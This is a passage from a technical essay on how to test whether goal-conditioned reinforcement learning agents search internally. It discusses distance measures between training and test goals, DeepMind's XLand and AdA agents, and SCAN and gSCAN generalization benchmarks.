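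The main weakness of compound divergence in testing for search is that new combinations can be easy. "Hold the sphere" has a divergence of 1 in the example above, but a player that can approach a sphere and grasp a cube may need no other skills to do it. The 400-entry table that handled 10^120 goals would do equally well on combinations absent from training.

### Support and density

The support of a training generator is the set of goals it can produce. The agent cannot have trained on a goal outside the support, however long training lasted. Within the support, density is how often the generator produces a given goal or similar ones.

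A goal that never came up in training can still be close to goals that did. Suppose a generator builds each goal by choosing 3 of XLand's 212 basic predicates at random, which gives 1,565,620 possible goals. In 700,000 draws, a given goal has about a 64% chance of never appearing. But 627 other goals share two of its three predicates, and the agent would have trained on those about 280 times in total.

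Experimenters should therefore count training goals that are close to a test goal, as well as exact matches. This requires a log of the goals the agent actually received, particularly if the goal generator adapts to the agent's progress, as XLand's does. The log should also include goals added by hindsight relabelling. Stooke and colleagues describe many of their hand-written test tasks as either "out-of-distribution" or extremely rare in their generated evaluation set, and it would be useful to know which description applies to each task.

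*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stricter split than the chessboard, with training goals clustered around the centre of the map and test goals around its edge. It measures the separation with total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible layouts, of the absolute difference between each layout's training and test probabilities. The distance approaches its maximum of 1 as the clustering gets tighter.

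The chessboard split also scores 1. Each black square has probability 1/32 in training and 0 in the test, each white square has the reverse, and half the sum of the differences is 1. Total variation distance shows that the two sets of goals don't overlap, but not how far apart they are. The Wasserstein distance measures that as the smallest average distance the training goals must move to become the test goals. On the chessboard this is one square, since we can pair every black square with a white neighbour. If training used the central sixteen squares and the test used the outermost ring, every goal would have to move at least two squares.

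### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often describe a test as interpolation if its goals lie between the training goals, and as extrapolation if they lie beyond them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies these words to factors that the experimenter controls, such as friction and gravity, depending on whether the test value is inside or outside the trained range. It calls a test combinatorial interpolation if the policy trained on each factor's test value separately but never on those values together. Generalization should be easier, according to the survey, if training varied the factors jointly. Ranges of the same width can contain different numbers of training examples, so a claim about extrapolation should give both the width and the number.

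This works well when a goal is a pair of coordinates or a target speed. For goals with many dimensions, researchers usually use the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band would make around them. A point inside the hull counts as interpolation and a point outside as extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

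2^(d/2) / d

In d dimensions, a new point from the same distribution as the training points is likely to fall inside their convex hull only if there are enough of them, about 51 for d = 20 but about 11 trillion for d = 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its boundary.

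Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues tested random subsets of the 512 dimensions in a trained network's representations of images. For ImageNet, with a million training images, 90% of test images fell inside the hull with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

When goals are lists of yes-or-no features, every new goal is extrapolation under the hull definition, even if it differs from a training goal by only one feature. Such goals are corners of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. A feature averages to exactly 1 only if it is 1 in every goal being averaged, and likewise for 0, so an average can equal the new goal only if every goal in it is identical to the new one.

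An agent's success at extrapolation is weak evidence of search if "extrapolation" only means going outside the convex hull of the training data. Image classifiers extrapolate in this sense on nearly every test image, and their success can be explained without internal search. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a point lies inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes. Experimenters who use the word should say which factors went beyond the training range and by how much.

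### Difference in required behaviour

None of the measures so far looks at what the agent has to do. A more direct approach is to take the best policy for each training goal, run it on the new goal, and see how much reward it earns. Let J_g(π) be the expected total reward of policy π on goal g, πᵢ the best policy for training goal gᵢ, and π* the best policy for g itself. With rewards that are never negative, we can define

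D_B(g) = 1 − (max over i of J_g(πᵢ)) / J_g(π*)

If the best possible policy earns 80 on the new goal and the most useful training policy earns 20, the distance is 0.75.

This measure gives a sensible answer for the missing ramp. A policy that always carries the cube down a ramp earns nothing when there isn't one, so the distance is 1 if no other training policy does better. The measure is ambiguous for the puzzle with three cubes, because many policies are equally good at "both near the purple cube". Some heap the cubes together and earn nothing on the stricter goal, while others happen to leave the black and yellow cubes apart and earn full reward. The distance could be 0 or 1 depending on which policy we pick. It makes more sense to use policies that training actually produces, preferably from several separate runs.

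With the coloured spheres, a policy that walks to the yellow sphere may earn nothing when the goal is purple, which would make the distance 1. To correct this, we must let the old policy act as if the colours were swapped. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) includes such a translation in its analysis of policy transfer. A function f matches each state of the new task to a state of the old one, and the policy takes the action it would have taken in the matching old state. With the colours swapped, the distance between the sphere goals is 0. But f must be simple. Otherwise we could match each new state to any old state where the policy happens to take the right action, and almost any policy would appear to solve almost any task.

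Tao and colleagues also define a distance between states of different tasks that combines rewards with what happens next:

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ × W(P₁(·|s, a), P₂(·|s′, a)) ]

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the two tasks, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the next state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. W is the Wasserstein distance between P₁ and P₂, using d as the distance between individual states. The definition is circular, but one can compute d by starting from zero and applying the formula repeatedly until d stops changing.

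If a player stays by the yellow sphere, far from the purple one, the rewards for the two sphere goals differ by 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the distance between this state in one task and the same state in the other is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100, the maximum possible. But the distance between this state and its mirror image in the other task, where the spheres have swapped colours, is 0 because all rewards and consequences match. Unlike the comparison of rewards, this measure can find the symmetry without anyone specifying that colour is irrelevant, provided we match each state to its closest counterpart.

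Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of two states differ by no more than d. They also prove that the loss from transferring a policy is at most a weighted sum of the distance between the tasks and the policy's loss on its original task. Like the bound for the nearest training task, these bounds are guarantees for small distances. Computing d requires the rewards and transition probabilities of both tasks, or enough samples to estimate them. This is far easier in a small grid than in a physical world seen through a camera.

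Measures of structure and measures of reuse can disagree. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two and suggest that the gain from reusing what an agent learned could in some ways be the best measure of similarity. However, they point out that most such measures require solving the new task first. This is a smaller problem for a test of search than for choosing what to transfer, which is their purpose, because the experimenter can train a separate specialist on the new goal to estimate J_g(π*) without the agent under test having to practise.

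Of the measures described here, reuse is the most directly relevant to how often an agent without search would pass. It still overestimates the difficulty of some goals, because it tests only one training policy at a time. If the new goal is to visit the red floor and then the blue one, neither the policy for red nor the policy for blue gets any reward on its own, but an agent that switches from the first to the second succeeds. A large distance would be more convincing if the comparison also included simple combinations of training policies.

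### The learner's own representation

Distances between goals also depend on how the agent receives them. Purple lies between red and blue if the network receives colours as amounts of red, green and blue, but if each colour has its own on/off input, purple is as far from red as green is. Training also never adjusts the connections from an input that is always off, so an agent tested zero-shot can't interpret a new colour given this way, though it could easily interpret the same colour given as amounts of red, green and blue.

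When goals are positions, the distance between them depends on how it is measured. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes spatial distance, which compares states directly or in a learned representation, from temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. Two points on the floor on either side of a wall may be a metre apart in space but sixty steps apart for the agent. Temporal distance can also depend on direction, since dropping off a ledge is quicker than walking back up. The survey finds that temporal distance better reflects what the task involves. However, a goal that takes many steps to reach isn't necessarily far from the training goals, because the route may only be a longer version of one the agent learned in training.

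One approach is to measure distance inside the trained network. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a learner that forms an internal summary of each task. In tasks that required running at a target speed, similar speeds usually had similar summaries. In tasks that required reaching a point, nearby points or points in similar directions tended to have similar summaries, though direction alone did not fully determine how similar the summaries were.

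An internal measure can show which goals the network treats alike, but relying on it alone is risky. A network that misreads purple as blue will place the two close together and fail, and one that has learned a useful general idea of colour may also place them close together but succeed. The learning that made the goal easy for the second network also made it look near, so the experimenter could discard good tests as too close to training. It seems better to choose goals using an external measure and use the internal one to help explain the results.

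Two-dimensional maps of goals are unreliable for measuring distance from the training goals. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to map the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies between the others, but all eight maps made it look as if many did.

### What to report

Anyone who claims that an agent succeeded on a distant goal should state:

- how training produced its goals, including any relabelled ones, and whether it could have produced this goal;
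- how the agent receives its goal, and whether it met every word or symbol in training;
- the measure of distance, with its formula and any changes it ignores, such as recolouring;
- the nearest training goal, written out in full, and how many others are almost as near;
- how far typical training goals are from their own nearest neighbours, which gives the number a scale;
- what the world is like in training and in the test, since the same goal can require different behaviour;
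- how much reward existing training policies earn on the goal, alone and in simple combinations.

Experimenters should choose the distance measure before they see the results, because there are so many that they could probably find one to make any successful goal look distant. It also helps to test goals at several distances and report the success rate at each. When the training goals are unknown, as with many language models, most of these measures can't be computed.

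For the puzzle with three cubes, a report might state that the nearest training goal was the same goal without its last condition, at a distance of 0.125, and that training goals are typically 0.1 from their nearest neighbours. By that measure, the puzzle is barely unusual. If the report adds that policies from ten training runs heaped the cubes together every time and earned no reward on the new goal, the reader has a much better reason to take a success seriously.

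## Held-out goals in procedurally generated worlds

The puzzle with three cubes comes from XLand, where DeepMind trained agents on hundreds of thousands of generated games and then tested them on others. Stooke and colleagues describe the training, the scores and several episodes in enough detail for us to ask whether an agent without search could have achieved each success.

### The games

An XLand world is a landscape of floors at different heights, usually connected by ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs that players can move. A player receives a small first-person image and can walk, look around, pick up an object with a beam and use one gadget. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or player for three seconds before returning it to where it started. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, and the player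 earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal holds. The player never sees this reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of predicates that must all be true at once. For example, a player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to see its opponent. Each game has two or three players, each with a goal that the others can't see.

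Stooke and colleagues count more than 10^18 possible goals with three options of three predicates each. The games they generated came from a smaller set, because each game uses at most six different predicates, and the generator makes three of those by recolouring the other three. There are 1,565,620 ways to choose three predicates (as counted earlier), 216 ways to recolour the objects, and about 2 million ways to arrange six predicates into a goal with up to three options. Multiplying these gives at most about 7 × 10^14 goals.

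That is still around a billion times the number of games any agent played. According to DeepMind's summary of the project, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which were combinations of games, worlds and co-players. At 900 steps per episode, it played each task about 65 times on average.

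### How training selected its tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn much from. Stooke and colleagues therefore ran both the agent and a player that acted at random ten times on each proposed task. They kept a task if the agent reliably beat the random player, the random player did badly, and the agent had not already mastered the task. In one example setting, the agent must beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten episodes. Another rejects any task on which the agent scores above 450 even once.

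They trained several agents in parallel and periodically replaced a weaker one with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one, including its thresholds for selecting tasks. They judged strength on a validation set of games that no agent trained on, so the process favoured agents that did well on unfamiliar games. Training ran for five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

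As the agents improved, the selected games became more competitive and had stronger opponents and fewer options. Agents also had to change more predicates before they could earn any reward. In an experiment with a later-generation set-up, removing task selection cut the score on the harder games by about 65%.

This selection affects which goals count as far from training. A task could enter training only if the agent already had some success with it, so tasks that needed a wholly new kind of plan were likely to be left out. But the final agent's own task log doesn't cover all the experience it learned from, because the agent imitated a teacher that had trained on tasks of its own.

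### What the test held out

The test set contains 1,678 pairs of a game and a world. The agent played each pair with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The generator excluded a game from training only if it matched a test game, and it applied a similar rule to worlds.

This rule holds out games, not individual goals. A game includes the goals of all its players, so an agent could train on a goal from the test set as long as its opponent's goal differed from the one in the test game.

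In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen. Stooke and colleagues kept this pair of goals out of training, but agents did play games in which their own goal was to see the other player and the other player's goal was something else. Since players can't see each other's goals, the seeker is tested on a goal it already had in training, and only the opponent's behaviour is new to it.

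Stooke and colleagues took 13 snapshots of the final agent during training and played them against one another. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking. They suggest that the agent learned the necessary skills in other games. This transfer is impressive, but we would expect it from heuristics that carry over between games.

Some of the 42 handwritten tasks are further from training. In one, two players cooperate to gather five particular objects in one place. This goal takes at least four "near" predicates joined by "and", but an option in a generated game has at most three, so the generator could not have produced it. The agent still earned reward, but it could have done so by carrying each named object to the same spot, which also works for two or three objects. Other handwritten tasks put a familiar goal in a world that the generator couldn't build, such as one with no ramp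 to the upper floor.

### What the scores mean

The final agent earned reward on 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the other 5% and concluded that a person could not have done them either. Most required the agent to make its opponent hold something or stand on a particular floor, which can be impossible without the opponent's help. In one task, a physics bug had put an object the agent needed out of reach.

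An agent counts as successful if it earns reward on just one step out of 900. In a handwritten task, the agent has to keep a sphere from touching the floor at the bottom of a slope, without holding it. The best fourth-generation agent picked the sphere up and dropped it, which counted as success because the agent earned reward while the sphere was in the air. The fifth-generation agent did much better, throwing the sphere up the slope and then often pinning it against a wall with its body.

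The other main result is a median score of 112%. For each goal, Stooke and colleagues divide the new agent's score by the best score that a mix of comparison agents could guarantee with any co-players. On half of the test, the agent beat that guaranteed score by at least 12%. The comparison agents came from earlier in the project, and some were trained on simpler versions of the games, so a score above 100% doesn't mean near-perfect play. If the best mix earned 200 of the 900 available points, an agent that earned 224 would score 112%.

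An agent can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. By the end of the second generation, the best agent earned reward on 91% of the test tasks, but it scored no more than 23% of the comparison score on its worst tenth of the tasks. By the final generation, that 23% had risen to 82%.

The handwritten tasks better show how close the agent came to optimal play. It averaged 585 points on them. No agent can earn more than 900, so this was at least 65% of the optimum. Stooke and colleagues then trained it on a selection of these tasks for another 100 million steps, about half an hour, and its score on them rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. An agent trained from scratch for as long reached 9%. The extra training may have improved its aim as well as its choice of plan, but the agent was clearly far from finding the best plan for each task on its first attempt.

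It seems reasonable to assume that an agent without search would pass at least 60% of the time on most of the generated test, because the games came from the same generator as the training games, some of the goals may have been identical, and a player with three options can earn its one step of reward in three ways. We can learn more from individual episodes, where the agent sometimes had to do things that training could not have taught it directly.

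### Changing options and changing goals

In one episode, the agent's goal has three options. The agent picks up a black pyramid and looks for a way to take it to the orange floor, which would satisfy the third option. About two and a half seconds in, it sees a yellow sphere, changes course and takes the pyramid to the sphere instead, which satisfies the first option.

The agent weighs plans against each other in a limited sense, using a comparison that its designers built into the network. Images first pass through a recurrent part, which has a memory but doesn't receive the goal. A "goal attention" module then uses this memory once for the whole goal and once for each option. Each time, it estimates how much reward the agent would earn by pursuing that goal or option until the end of the episode. The one with the highest estimate has the most influence on the next action. In the episode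 with the pyramid, the estimate for the first option rose sharply when the sphere came into view.

The module compares alternatives by a predicted consequence at decision time, which might count as internal search under a generous definition. But it compares at most four alternatives, all supplied by the goal, and predicts only a total reward, not the steps in between. It would not help the player on the ledge, who must choose between taking the ramp and pushing the cube off, because that player's goal has only one option. A learned heuristic such as "pursue whichever option has its objects in view" would also explain the episode.

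Stooke and colleagues also changed the agent's goal during an episode, which never happened in training. They used 500 test tasks with single-predicate goals and lengthened the episodes by half. The agent spent the first third of each episode on one goal and the remaining 900 steps on another. For comparison, they also ran the agent with its memory wiped when the goal changed. The two versions scored almost exactly the same.

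Wentworth's "retargetable" describes this well, but a policy π(s, g) without any search can also be retargeted, since it reads the current goal at every step. Stooke and colleagues themselves say the architecture is "arguably" responsible, because it separates the part that depends on the goal from the part that doesn't. The goals were also not really new, since there are only 424 goals with one predicate, counting negations, and an agent that had played 700,000 games had almost certainly trained on nearly all of them.

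If anything, the comparison hints at a lack of planning. The agent with its memory intact had already spent a minute in that world when the goal changed. A planner that remembered where it had seen ramps and objects should have had a head start over one with no memory, but the agent showed little or no such advantage. This is only a hint, because the unfamiliar change of goal might have hurt the agent about as much as its memory helped. An experimenter could easily test this by varying how much the agent sees before the change.

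### The improvised ramp

In the most impressive episode, the agent starts on a low floor, and its goal is to be near a purple pyramid on a higher one, but there is no ramp. The generator always included a way up in training, so the agent had never met this situation.

The agent walks around the raised block, then starts throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab lands with one end on the upper floor. The agent freezes the slab in place, climbs it and reaches the pyramid. DeepMind shows the agent solving this task in several different ways, so the ramp wasn't a single fluke. Neither account gives a success rate.

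An agent with general search might have pictured the slab as a ramp and thrown it there on purpose. Stooke and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or that throwing things around may be a heuristic for when it does not know what to do. DeepMind says such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occur consistently.

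The agent's estimate of its future reward suggests that the ramp was accidental. The estimate rose sharply only after the slab was frozen in place and the agent could see the pyramid beyond it. If the agent had planned the ramp, one might expect the estimate to rise earlier, when it picked up the slab or threw it. This evidence isn't decisive, because one part of a network could plan without affecting the reward estimate computed in another.

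Freezing the slab is harder to dismiss, because the agent did it before the estimate rose and at just the right moment. To judge it, we would need to know how often the agent freezes objects when this serves no purpose. If it freezes most things it throws, the timing is weak evidence.

### Shuffling cubes

In the puzzle with three cubes, the agent first brings all three together. At around ten seconds it looks at the result, which breaks the condition that the black and yellow cubes stay apart, and then keeps rearranging the cubes for the next few dozen seconds. At about fifty seconds the cubes happen to land in an arrangement that works, and the agent looks at them again and stops.

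This is a kind of external search, because the agent tries out each arrangement with cubes in the environment and checks the result. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may be a general fallback for when the agent cannot work out the answer. It requires only a tendency to keep moving objects and an ability to recognize success.

Falling back on trial and error can be very effective when one rewarded step counts as a pass. Suppose each rearrangement takes five seconds and has a 10% chance of satisfying the goal. The agent can try 24 arrangements in a two-minute episode, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^24, or about 92%. An agent that planned the arrangement would not need most of those attempts, so the time to the first reward is more informative than whether the agent ever earned one.

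Training could also have taught the agent this habit. In the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues rewarded agents for alternately satisfying and undoing a goal. They called this self reward-play and found that it greatly improved exploration, because it encouraged agents to interact with the world. Later generations were trained on the ordinary reward, which favors stopping once the goal is satisfied, but each began by imitating its teacher only on steps that followed an unrewarded state. An agent trained this way could easily learn to move things around while it is failing and leave them alone when it succeeds. Nobody tested this explanation, but it accounts for both the cubes and the ramp without any planning.

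### Where the agent failed

The agent never earned any reward on six of the 42 handwritten tasks. Stooke and colleagues also describe levels where the agent had to build several ramps in a row, and it failed at those too. These failures are easier to explain if the agent makes ramps by throwing objects around than if it knows how to build one on purpose, since the second ramp is much like the first. If throwing objects produced a usable ramp in 30% of episodes, it would produce two in succession in about 9% and three in under 3%, even with plenty of time. The agent never succeeded on a handwritten task that required using objects to reach a higher floor. The task's description would fit the level with the improvised ramp, but Stooke and colleagues do not explain how the two are related.

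In another task, a chasm separates the agent from its target, and the agent has to build a way across. It earned reward when the gap was small but not when it was larger. In the failures that Stooke and colleagues describe, the agent fell in and could not get out. No training world had a place where the agent could get trapped, and they suggest that agents assume this can't happen. A heuristic of heading straight for the target would produce the same fall, but so would a planner whose model wrongly predicted that it could walk out. The agent had met plenty of walls that it couldn't climb without a ramp, so a good model would have predicted the trap, but we do not know whether the agent's model was that good.

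In two tasks, an opponent follows the agent wherever it goes, and the agent earns reward when the opponent stands on a certain floor. The agent only has to walk there and wait, but it never did. It couldn't see the opponent's goal, so it would first have had to notice that it was being followed, perhaps by moving about and watching the opponent. After half an hour of further training on the easier version, it consistently led the opponent to the floor. The necessary actions were well within its abilities, so before that training it had lacked either an understanding of the other player or the planning to use that understanding.

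A version of rock-paper-scissors provides an easier test of planning. The agent can earn reward by holding a yellow, purple or black sphere, depending on what its opponent holds. The opponent always goes for yellow, so the agent only needs to pick up the purple sphere, which earns reward even while the opponent keeps the yellow one. Instead, the final agent steals the yellow sphere and fends off the opponent's attempts to get it back. This earns reward, but neither this agent nor its predecessor deliberately sought out the purple sphere. An agent that compared all three options well should have found the easier one, particularly with a module designed to compare them.

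The evidence for heuristics is mixed. The agent failed a task where it could see a cube but couldn't walk straight to it, which suggests it just heads towards what it sees. But it earned reward on a similar task where the target was a floor, so it could at least sometimes take a detour. It also managed tasks where it had to remember which of two paths led to the right cube after both cubes had gone out of sight.

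Together, these episodes are stronger evidence for a large collection of flexible heuristics, with some built-in comparison of options, than for general search. But there are only a handful of episodes and handwritten levels, most of them without success rates, so they can't rule out some limited planning. Stooke and colleagues seem inclined to agree, since they repeatedly call the agent's general behaviours heuristic.

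### What the network represents

Stooke and colleagues also recorded the activity of the agent's network at 180,000 moments of play and grouped moments with similar activity, using a method called a Kohonen network. If the agent is holding an object in most of a group's moments, for instance, one can guess that it is holding an object at any moment in that group. They counted a property as represented if such guesses were at least 80% accurate, giving equal weight to cases where the property was true and cases where it was false.

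By this standard, the network represents whether the episode is in its first half, whether the agent is holding something and whether its goal is currently satisfied. The agent never sees its reward, but it was separately trained to predict which of the goal's predicates were true, which gives it most of what it needs to recognize success. The trial-and-error explanation of the cube puzzle requires this ability.

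None of the parts of the network that Stooke and colleagues examined represented the truth of every predicate in the goal, including predicates from options the agent was not pursuing. They conclude that the agent attends mainly to whatever matters for its current option. That makes it less likely that the agent keeps detailed plans for several options at once, but it could still plan within one of them. None of the properties they tested concerns the future, such as where the agent will be in ten seconds or which object it will pick up next, so the analysis could not have found a plan even if there was one.

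### Agents that practise on the test task

Two years later, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described a successor called AdA in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA gets several attempts at a new task and is meant to improve from one to the next without changing its network's weights. In a study with human players, it adapted about as quickly as they did.

AdA plays in XLand 2.0, which adds production rules to the original worlds. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. Each game can have several rules, and the designers can hide any of them, fully or partly. The team puts the number of possible tasks at more than 10^40. Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and a training episode has up to six trials. After each trial, the world returns to its starting state, except for the direction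 the agent faces, but the agent keeps its memory.

Once AdA has had a practice attempt, the test is no longer zero-shot, which changes what a success shows about search. Unlike the earlier agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, so it can detect that something worked without modeling why.

Suppose each trial starts with four objects, and the goal is to hold a black cube, which doesn't exist yet. Combining one of the six possible pairs of objects produces the cube, combining any other pair makes both objects vanish, and the rules are hidden. A player that tries a different pair in each trial, and repeats whatever earned reward, will find the right pair by the sixth trial. It doesn't need to compare plans by their predicted consequences, or even use the description of the goal. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven",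 and this player would look much the same from the outside.

Such a player's actions depend on what it has learned since the episode began, so it is not just applying a fixed response to each situation. The team attributes this to an implicit learning algorithm that the agent's memory acquires through training on repeated trials. But that algorithm is still a product of training, and an agent can run it without forming a plan. Improvement over several trials is therefore evidence of fast learning, but only weak evidence of internal search.

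AdA's training method includes a model that predicts rewards, future values and the agent's own actions over the next four steps. The agent receives every fourth frame at 30 frames per second, so four steps take about half a second, which is far too short to fetch two objects and combine them. Training uses the model to improve the policy, and the team doesn't describe AdA searching through the model's predictions before it acts. Any longer planning would have to take place inside the network's memory, a large transformer that wasn't designed to plan.

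An experimenter could still use XLand 2.0 for a zero-shot test by leaving every rule visible and looking only at the first trial. The agent could then, in principle, work out the whole sequence before moving. If the rules are hidden, even a perfect planner may fail the first trial for lack of information.

The most useful games would be those in which two rules need the same object. If the yellow sphere can combine with either the black cube or the purple pyramid, but only combining it with the cube leads to the goal, choosing the pyramid uses up the sphere and ruins the trial. An agent that combined the first pair it found would often fail, while one that looked ahead through the rules would not. Running the same agent with a misleading description of the goal would also help. If it still achieved the original goal just as often by the sixth trial, its success would be due more to rewarded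 trial and error than to its use of the goal description.

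## Tests with new combinations of instructions

In XLand, a generator chose which combinations of predicates the agent trained on. Researchers who study language in neural networks choose the combinations themselves. They remove every training example that contains certain combinations of words, keep other examples that contain each of those words, and measure how often the trained network handles the missing combinations.

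Most of these tests include a control called a random split, in which the test commands are a random sample of all commands. If a network does well on the random split but badly on the withheld combinations, it has learned the words and the actions but probably has trouble combining them.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the test that started much of this work. SCAN has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and the network must translate each one into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. On a random split, the best recurrent network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. Another network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of all commands.

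SCAN's actions don't affect an environment, and each command has exactly one correct translation, so there are no alternative plans to compare. A short program that looks up each verb and applies rules such as "for 'x twice', do x and then x again" would get every command right. A perfect score on SCAN shows that a network combines words systematically, but it is no evidence of search.

Two later tests add an environment in which the agent carries out the instructions. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, introduced gSCAN ("grounded SCAN"), which places the commands in a grid of coloured circles, squares and cylinders. The network sees the command and the starting grid, then writes its whole sequence of actions, which counts as correct only if every action is right. It learns by imitating more than 300,000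 demonstrations. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that sees a simulated 3D room in the first person and manipulates the objects in it. Their agent is goal-conditioned in the full sense, since it receives the instruction at every step and uses it to choose its next action.

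### A familiar attribute on a familiar object

The easiest combinations pair an attribute with an object. In one gSCAN split, red squares appear in the background during training but are never the target. The network learns to walk to red circles and blue squares, and is then tested on walking to red squares. It got 23.5% of these commands exactly right, compared with 97.7% on the random split. When the command contained the phrase "the red square", it succeeded only 8.5% of the time, about half the rate expected from picking an object at random and walking to it correctly.

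A technique called GECA raised the overall score to 78.8%. It finds phrases that occur in similar contexts and swaps them to create extra training examples, so "walk to a red circle" can become "walk to a red square", with a red square in the grid to match. Red squares are then no longer a held-out target. Anyone measuring distance from the training goals has to include these generated examples, as they would include goals added by hindsight relabelling.

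Another split tests whether the network treats "small" as relative. In training, circles of one size are never the correct "small circle", although they do appear as "the circle" or "the big circle". The network scored 35% on this split. When the command also gave the colour, it scored 53%, about what it would get by guessing between the two circles of that colour.

Hill and colleagues found much better results with colours and shapes. In a 3D room, their agent chose correctly between two objects 97% of the time when the instruction paired a colour and a shape for the first time. They also compared an agent that could move around with a classifier that saw only the first image and answered "left" or "right". The two networks were identical except for the final layer. The agent scored 100% on new pairs and the classifier scored 80%. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's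 more varied views of each object, which work like extra training data.

In all of these tests, the new part of the task is identifying the target. Once the agent has found the red square, it can walk there just as it walks to anything else.

### A familiar verb in a new construction

For a harder test, Lake and Baroni trained networks on "jump" by itself, along with "walk", "run" and "look" in every construction. They then tested commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best of the 180 versions they tried got 1.2% of these commands right. When they did the same with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network scored 90.3%.

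The networks had seen the action of turning left in many other commands, such as "walk left", but had seen the action of jumping only with the command "jump" by itself. So the withheld commands were equally new as strings of words, but the networks had far more relevant experience with turning left than with jumping. Adding 8 combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

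Even the network that did well with "turn left" made strange mistakes. In a typical run, it correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A tester who sampled only a few commands could easily have missed such mistakes and concluded that the network had learned a general rule.

Researchers soon found ways to improve the scores. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement on "jump" from a network that handles the structure of a command separately from the meanings of its words. Ruis and colleagues describe several other methods that solve parts of SCAN. One designs the network to treat verbs as interchangeable. Another, an early form of meta-learning, trains the network on many short episodes that assign meanings to words at random, so it has to learn how to use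 a new word. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that training a standard network on many small grammars made it behave systematically.

These methods teach a network that "jump" works like other verbs, and none of them requires it to compare plans. Meta-learning also changes what counts as far from training. If a network has practised with thousands of small languages, a new one may be similar to those, even if the network has never seen any of the words used that way. The tester should therefore compare the whole test episode with the training episodes, as well as the individual commands.

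*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of words that the networks already knew well, such as "jump around right", and found considerable generalization in some cases. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

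On gSCAN, results with new verb combinations varied widely. Moving a heavy object one cell takes two pushes or pulls, while a light one takes one. In training, the network had pulled squares of one heavy size but never pushed them, though it had pushed other heavy objects. In the test, it pushed these squares correctly 92.5% of the time. It scored only 22.7% when it had to pull something "while spinning", although it had trained on more than 66,000 examples of the adverb and 68,000 of the verb. After 50 examples of "cautiously", which means looking both ways before each step, it applied the word correctly in only 4.6% of new cases.

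These scores are now out of date. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a general-purpose transformer did well on most of the splits and beat several more specialized methods. Its attention mechanism lets it relate words in the command to objects in the grid. Many of the remaining errors came from difficulty with the language, regardless of what the grid contained. A better way of connecting words to objects was therefore enough to do well on most of gSCAN, without a planner in the design.

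The agent in the 3D room could also apply verbs to objects it had not practiced them on. Hill and colleagues trained it to find every object in a set but lift only some of them, and it then lifted the others almost perfectly. After learning to put some objects on a bed or a tray, it did the same with other objects more than 90% of the time. Placing an object this way takes around 50 actions, including steering it past the head of the bed and dropping it gently. But as Hill and colleagues point out, lifting in their simulation hardly depends on an object's shape. A learned routine for lifting would work as well on a helicopter as on a pencil, provided the agent could recognize the helicopter.

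Changing the agent's view of the world also had a large effect. In a smaller version of the putting test, the agent trained with three objects and was tested on seven others. It succeeded 63% of the time in the 3D room but only 40% in a flat grid seen from above. When the view of the grid was centred on the agent, the score rose to 60%. The instructions and network were the same in both versions of the grid, so a tester who used only one could have badly misjudged how well this kind of agent generalizes.

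### Longer sequences

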